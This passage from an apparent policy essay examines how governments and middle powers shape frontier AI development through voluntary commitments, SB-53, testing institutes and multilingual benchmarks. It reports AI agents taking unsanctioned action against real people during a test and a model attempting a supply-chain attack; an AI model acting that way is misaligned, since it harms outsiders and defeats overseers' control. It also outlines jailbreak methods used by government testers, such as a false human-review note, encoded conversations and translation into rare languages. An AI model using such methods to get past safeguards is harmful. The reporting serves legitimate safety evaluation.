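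The White House accord now also has deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the president's AI task force expects companies to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December. Internal controls and independent compliance committees are due a month later. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Companies may still take these deadlines more seriously than the Seoul one, because the US government showed in June that it could cut off foreign users' access to a model within hours.

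### Do companies sign only what suits them?

Sceptics object that developers sign only what they already intend to do, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The leading developers had frameworks before Seoul, the Paris Call expressly accommodates existing practices, and eight companies missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months without any penalty. Anthropic changed a promise when it became burdensome to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

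Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same objection about treaties. But a company's promise to do what it already plans can still matter if the plan later becomes less convenient.

Suppose a developer plans a round of safety tests that costs $3 million and is worth $5 million to it, because the tests catch faults that would upset customers. It promises publicly to run them. A year later a competitor is about to release a better model, and the delay raises the cost of testing to $10 million. Without the promise, the developer would skip the tests. If breaking the promise would cost it another $8 million in lost customers and staff, it runs them. But if the delay costs $100 million, it breaks the promise anyway. (These figures are invented.)

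Publishing a commitment exposes the developer to criticism for breaking it, because outsiders can't object to a change they don't know about. Stelling and colleagues showed that xAI had replaced firm commitments in its risk policy with "may", which they could do only because both versions were public. This protection is fairly weak, though. xAI doesn't seem to have suffered much for the change, and few customers compare versions of a risk policy when choosing a chatbot.

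Supporters of voluntary commitments also reply that a published framework gives legislators something to copy. California's SB-53 is a good test of this claim.

### What California copied

Under SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. METR compares the law's wording with passages from the companies' own frameworks, and the two are closely similar. For example, the developer must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may have several tiers. The policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 already used tiered thresholds. Anthropic and GovAI both say that such frameworks helped shape SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code.

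California's law goes further than the Seoul commitments in some ways. Companies it covers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking them. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which addresses one of the main complaints about xAI and Google DeepMind. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which no foreign market rule would affect.

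But legislators left out the companies' boldest promise, which was not to develop or release a model whose risks exceed their thresholds. SB-53 mostly requires a company to describe what it will do and then do it. The fine is also small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

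A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less. A developer that commits to external audits can be fined for skipping one, but it can avoid that risk by saying only that it "may" arrange them. Anthropic meets the law's requirements through documents that include a separate compliance framework, which probably keeps the law from applying to its more ambitious goals. This lets the company keep setting such goals without risking a fine, but it also means that nobody can enforce them.

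The reply therefore holds for disclosure but not, so far, for limits on development. It is also unclear how much the Seoul summit contributed, since Californian legislators could have copied Anthropic's 2023 policy without it. The summit's most likely contribution was to increase the number of companies publishing frameworks from a few to a dozen, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which made it harder for the industry to argue that publishing one was impractical.

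South Korea and the United Kingdom may have helped bring about a binding rule for developers they couldn't regulate themselves, by getting the companies to sign a text that California's legislature, which had authority over them, could later use. The two countries had no control over what California did with the idea, and California dropped the part that would have limited what companies build.

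## Influence through testing and technical standards

A government can also influence a developer by being useful to it. If government testers find a fault before release, the developer avoids having someone else find it later. If several countries accept the same test result, the developer doesn't have to prove the same thing to each of them. Neither benefit depends on a law or on access to a market.

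Suppose, hypothetically, that working with a government's testers costs a developer $1 million per model in staff time. The testers have a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that the developer would have missed, and that fault would have cost it $30 million in lost customers and emergency repairs. Testing is therefore worth $3 million to the developer on average, more than it costs, so the developer would cooperate without being threatened. But it would repair a fault only if the repair cost less than leaving the fault alone.

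### The UK AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. Developers voluntarily give it access to models before release. By May 2024, the institute was testing models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to carry out tasks on their own, and the strength of their safeguards, according to its published updates. It has since tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and has attacked companies' internal systems for catching misbehaving models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described the aim as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

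The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, as well as early copies of their chatbots. This access matters because a model usually has several layers of protection. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, an ordinary user can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate classifier blocked the answer. Testers who can switch off one layer at a time can check whether each would hold if the others failed.

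Both companies described some of the resulting repairs in September 2025. Anthropic fixed a flaw that had let government testers get past an early version of its classifiers by adding a note that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the request. The testers also built a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards for many different harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. OpenAI received more than a dozen reports from the British institute on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and made changes that included retraining classifiers.

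These repairs largely meet the three tests of influence. The companies changed their safeguards in response to particular findings, which revealed faults their own staff had missed. Some of the work was on prototypes that no customer had used, so it counts as development, and the safeguards protect users everywhere. The companies might have found the same faults later without help. Anthropic also credits the British institute jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the British contribution is hard to separate. Even so, the repairs are stronger evidence of a middle power affecting frontier development than any found in the regional texts.

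The repairs have not made the models secure. The AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, although its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, roughly the difference between ten minutes and a working day. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

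### What access by consent leaves out

The institute can't demand access to a model or delay its release. A developer that expects a bad result can legally refuse testing, or give the testers a few days when they need weeks.

Consent probably also affects what the public learns. The 22 models in Raconteur's figures were anonymous, and the magazine counted only two detailed published evaluations by the institute. The institute has published more since, including assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. But a bank in Jakarta that reads only the anonymous results will learn that every model has weaknesses but not which one to avoid.

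Testing an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's consent. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. But Moonshot AI had no obligation to use the findings in its next model.

Testing can also cause harm. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It has since tightened security around its tests. Because one of the most experienced public testers failed to contain the agents it was testing, developers can now reasonably ask whether a new institute in Nairobi or Hanoi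 could contain their most capable models.

Britain's AI Safety Institute would be expensive to copy. Within about six months of its founding, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. Most ASEAN and African Union members couldn't hire a team like that alone, but a few of them together might.

### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore took a cheaper approach. In 2022, its government launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own systems. For example, a bank that uses a model to approve loans answers a checklist about how it manages the model, then runs technical tests, such as one that checks whether the model treats men and women with similar incomes alike. The software produces a report that the bank can show to customers. The toolkit sets no pass mark, and the report doesn't certify that the system is safe.

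In 2023 Singapore's government released the code for its AI Verify testing toolkit through a foundation whose members include Google, Microsoft and IBM. The same year, Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) matched AI Verify's checks to NIST's risk framework, so a company could use much of the same work in both countries. This gives companies a reason to use the toolkit beyond access to Singapore's small market.

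AI Verify was designed for older kinds of AI. In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation added Project Moonshot, a separate tool for large language models. The following year it paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. They tested finished applications, such as a chatbot connected to a company's own documents, rather than the underlying models. If the chatbot gave wrong answers, the company could change its instructions or the documents without involving the model's developer. AI Verify therefore mostly influences deployers, though a developer might hear about a fault if many deployers traced it to the same model.

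Singapore has also tested models directly. In late 2024 it brought together people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. They wrote prompts in English and regional languages, which can reveal faults an English speaker in California would probably miss, such as a stereotype about a particular Indonesian ethnic group. The developers could use the findings but hadn't promised to retrain their models.

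### Joint tests across ten languages

The international network of government AI testing institutes dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only member from ASEAN, and Kenya is the only one from Africa. China is not a member.

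In the network's second joint exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested how well two open-weight models follow safety rules in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Kenya was among the other participants, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.

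For each prompt, the testers recorded the model's answer and had another AI system judge whether it was acceptable. People who spoke the language also reviewed answers, so the institutes could see where the automatic judge went wrong. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the judge both varied by language and by kind of harm. The institutes also found that translations had to fit the local culture. A word-for-word translation of English slang for a drug, for instance, may mean nothing in Malay, and a model that fails to recognise the request will appear to have refused it.

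This exercise is a working example of the language test that the regional texts lack. Its design limited its direct influence on developers, because the institutes chose models that the public could already download and mainly wanted to improve their methods. A developer could voluntarily change its development process by using those methods on its next model before release.

A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The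 AI Office can now fine developers, so methods it worked out with Kenya and Singapore could eventually affect how it enforces a binding law.

The network has since become more technical. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). Members now publish shared advice on how to run and report tests. In a February statement, NIST (2026) said that CAISI, the American institute, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

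### Do developers use tests in regional languages?

Gaps in language coverage can be serious. In 2023, researchers at Brown University used ordinary software to translate 520 harmful requests into several less common languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of them.

Frontier developers report some results in African and Southeast Asian languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On simple science questions in Hausa, GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 6.1% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI also paid translators to put a well-known set of exam questions into 14 languages, including Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. Google's November 2025 results for Gemini 3 Pro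 include Global PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning that researchers from dozens of countries wrote for more than 100 languages.

Anthropic adopted OpenAI's translated test questions to report how well Claude performs in each language, though no government asked it to. The questions were free, professional translators had checked the wording, and customers could easily compare the results. A regional body that wants developers to use its own test could offer the same advantages.

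Benchmarks from regional institutions have had less success. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, developed SEA-HELM, which covers languages including Filipino, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It tests cultural knowledge and the detection of toxic language as well as general ability. AI Singapore runs it on commercial models and publishes a ranking, but neither OpenAI's GPT-4o report nor Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro include it.

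The tests that developers do report also mostly measure ability. A model that answers Swahili exam questions well may still give a Swahili speaker instructions for making a poison, and its better Swahili could make those instructions clearer.

It is harder to establish whether developers train against these benchmarks. Training on the test questions would make the test worthless, since the model could memorise the answers. A company can legitimately respond to a low score in Yoruba by adding Yoruba text to the next model's training data, but companies rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to trace such a decision. The nearest evidence is from India. In 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, a test of Indian languages and culture, and kept questions that its own strongest models had answered badly, presumably intending to improve on them. However, India is a huge market for ChatGPT and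 OpenAI wrote the test itself, so a better score in Telugu would be weak evidence of the Indian government's influence.

### Certifying AI for rivals

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, gives a more ambitious account of what trusted testers could achieve. The paper is about "technological swing states", middle powers that have technical capacity and aren't firmly tied to either the United States or China. Its argument can be separated into five premises:

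1. Frontier models are opaque, and even full access to a model's numerical values may not reveal why it gave an answer.
2. Governments therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure.
3. The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises.
4. Some middle powers have the skill and the standing with both sides to do it for them.
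5. Certifying systems and reconciling different countries' rules gives those middle powers influence over how AI is governed.

The British institute's work supports the first two premises up to a point. Tran compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve on the basis of trials without fully understanding how each drug works. The institute similarly found faults by attacking the safeguards, without explaining the model's inner workings. But it did better when it had details that the companies normally keep secret. Some of the opacity therefore comes from the companies' secrecy, which they can lift for testers they trust.

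Tran's third premise, that each power would doubt the other's own test results, is probably right, but the fourth is much weaker. Britain is a close American partner and assessed a Chinese model with the US government, so Beijing has little reason to treat it as neutral. The testing network includes the United States, whose institute openly promotes American interests, and leaves out China. Singapore is better placed, because it cooperates with both countries and has brought their researchers together. But neither AI Verify, which doesn't issue certificates, nor the joint tests, which used models that anyone could download, required a developer to trust Singapore with a secret.

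In none of Tran's cases did Washington or Beijing accept a middle power's certificate for the other's AI. South Korea obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with US equipment, but its leverage came from making memory chips. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to get more emphasis on development in later AI negotiations. Singapore published a governance framework in 2019 that industry groups used as a template. In these cases, middle powers influenced trade rules and the wording of texts. Tran presents the paper as an initial exploration that stops short of a full causal theory.

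A real test of the argument would be for the United States and China to agree that their companies won't release a model that substantially helps people make biological weapons, and to ask Singapore to check. OpenAI and Alibaba would each let Singaporean inspectors test an unreleased model in a secure room, and the inspectors would report only whether it passed. If the inspectors included tests in Malay and a company had to retrain its model to pass, Singapore would have changed frontier development. But both companies would first have to believe that nothing would leak to the other side, and both governments would have to accept a failed result. If either government could dismiss Singapore as certifier after one unwelcome finding, Singapore would have an incentive to avoid such findings.

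The language benchmarks suggest that a trusted certifier isn't always necessary. Anthropic could use OpenAI's questions because anyone can run them and check the score. Certification matters more for tests that would be dangerous to publish or that require access to a model before release.

### What Japan and Australia have offered ASEAN

Two middle powers with their own AI safety institutes announced help for ASEAN in Manila in November 2026. On 17 November, Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership, which will look for ways to address new vulnerabilities that AI creates, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). The day before, Australia announced a digital package that will support AI safety standards and prepare workers for digital jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Announces ASEAN Digital, Energy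 Packages at Manila Summit* (2026). The Queenslander adds that the package is meant to reduce regulatory and technical barriers to the digital economy.

| | Japan's partnership | Australia's digital package |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Address new AI vulnerabilities | AI safety standards, digital skills, fewer barriers to digital trade |
| Staff | None announced | None announced |
| Money | No sum announced | No sum announced |
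| Access to frontier models | None announced | None announced |

The $4.5 billion that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, mentioned at the summit was Australian investment across Southeast Asia under an earlier economic strategy, not funding for AI testing. Neither country could promise access to Claude or ChatGPT without the developer's agreement.

Japan's earlier work with ASEAN suggests what its partnership might become. In October 2025 Japan proposed an AI initiative that, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes training, help with national AI strategies and cooperation on AI security. Meeting in Hanoi in January 2026, Japanese and ASEAN digital ministers adopted their first joint statement on AI. Japan's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said afterwards that many ASEAN countries had stressed the importance of AI that reflects their own languages and cultures, and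 of a foundation that avoids "excessive reliance on foreign systems" (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026)). This could lead Japan to help them build regional models. Southeast Asians might then get better AI in Thai or Khmer without OpenAI changing how it trains its models.

Both countries could also offer expertise in testing. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* ["Japanese and South Korean AI safety bodies hold first joint technical meeting"], 2026). Australia's institute agreed in May to share research and good testing practice with the British one. On 24 November Australia and Singapore signed a statement on AI that commits them to help shape "regional and global approaches" (Xinhua, *Australia, Singapore to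 deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies*, 2026). If Japan sent five testers to the ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur and Australia paid for translators, the network could rerun the ten-language exercise in Khmer, Lao and Burmese for far less than a second British institute would cost.

### Competition from private evaluators

Developers may not need foreign government testers for much longer. Private evaluators now work inside some American AI companies, and the White House accord that six of those companies signed in September encourages such partnerships. The US government's CAISI also tests models before release for cybersecurity and national security risks. Private evaluators can work alongside engineers, examine a model while it is still in training, and report a fault the same day. A British or Singaporean official who gets a nearly finished model for two weeks may find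 only faults that the private evaluators have already found.

In the example at the start, government testing was worth $3 million to the developer and cost it $1 million. If private evaluators catch 80% of the same faults first, the government's testing is worth only $600,000, and the developer no longer has a commercial reason to allow it.

Supporters of public testing have three replies, the first of which is that public evaluators are more independent. A private evaluator may rely on a developer for fees or future contracts, and will find it difficult to publish findings that would end the relationship. Taxpayers fund the British institute, so it loses no income if it annoys a company. But it still depends on the company for access, and governments have their own interests, such as attracting the developer's next data centre.

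For the most dangerous capabilities, government testers' stronger advantage is probably their classified knowledge. An official who knows which step in making a weapon has caused real attempts to fail can tell whether a model's answer would help with it, and can test for this without making the step public. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's intelligence services. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both expanded their work with the institute in the year to May 2026, which suggests that they still found it useful. Only a few governments with large security services have this advantage, though, and most members of ASEAN and the African Union don't.

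Many more governments have the advantage of knowing local languages. A private evaluator can hire Khmer speakers, but someone has to pay them, and a developer with few customers in Cambodia may not want to. A public body can pay for the test because Cambodians need it. Suppose testers with the right languages have a one-in-twenty chance of finding another $30 million fault that the private evaluators would miss. This adds $1.5 million to the value of the government's work and brings it to $2.1 million, so the developer again has reason to let the testers in. If the fault would embarrass the company only in Cambodia and cost it $1 million, the same chance is worth just $50,000. The government's work would then be worth $650,000, and the developer would gain from letting the testers in only if they saved it more than $350,000 of its $1 million in staff time.
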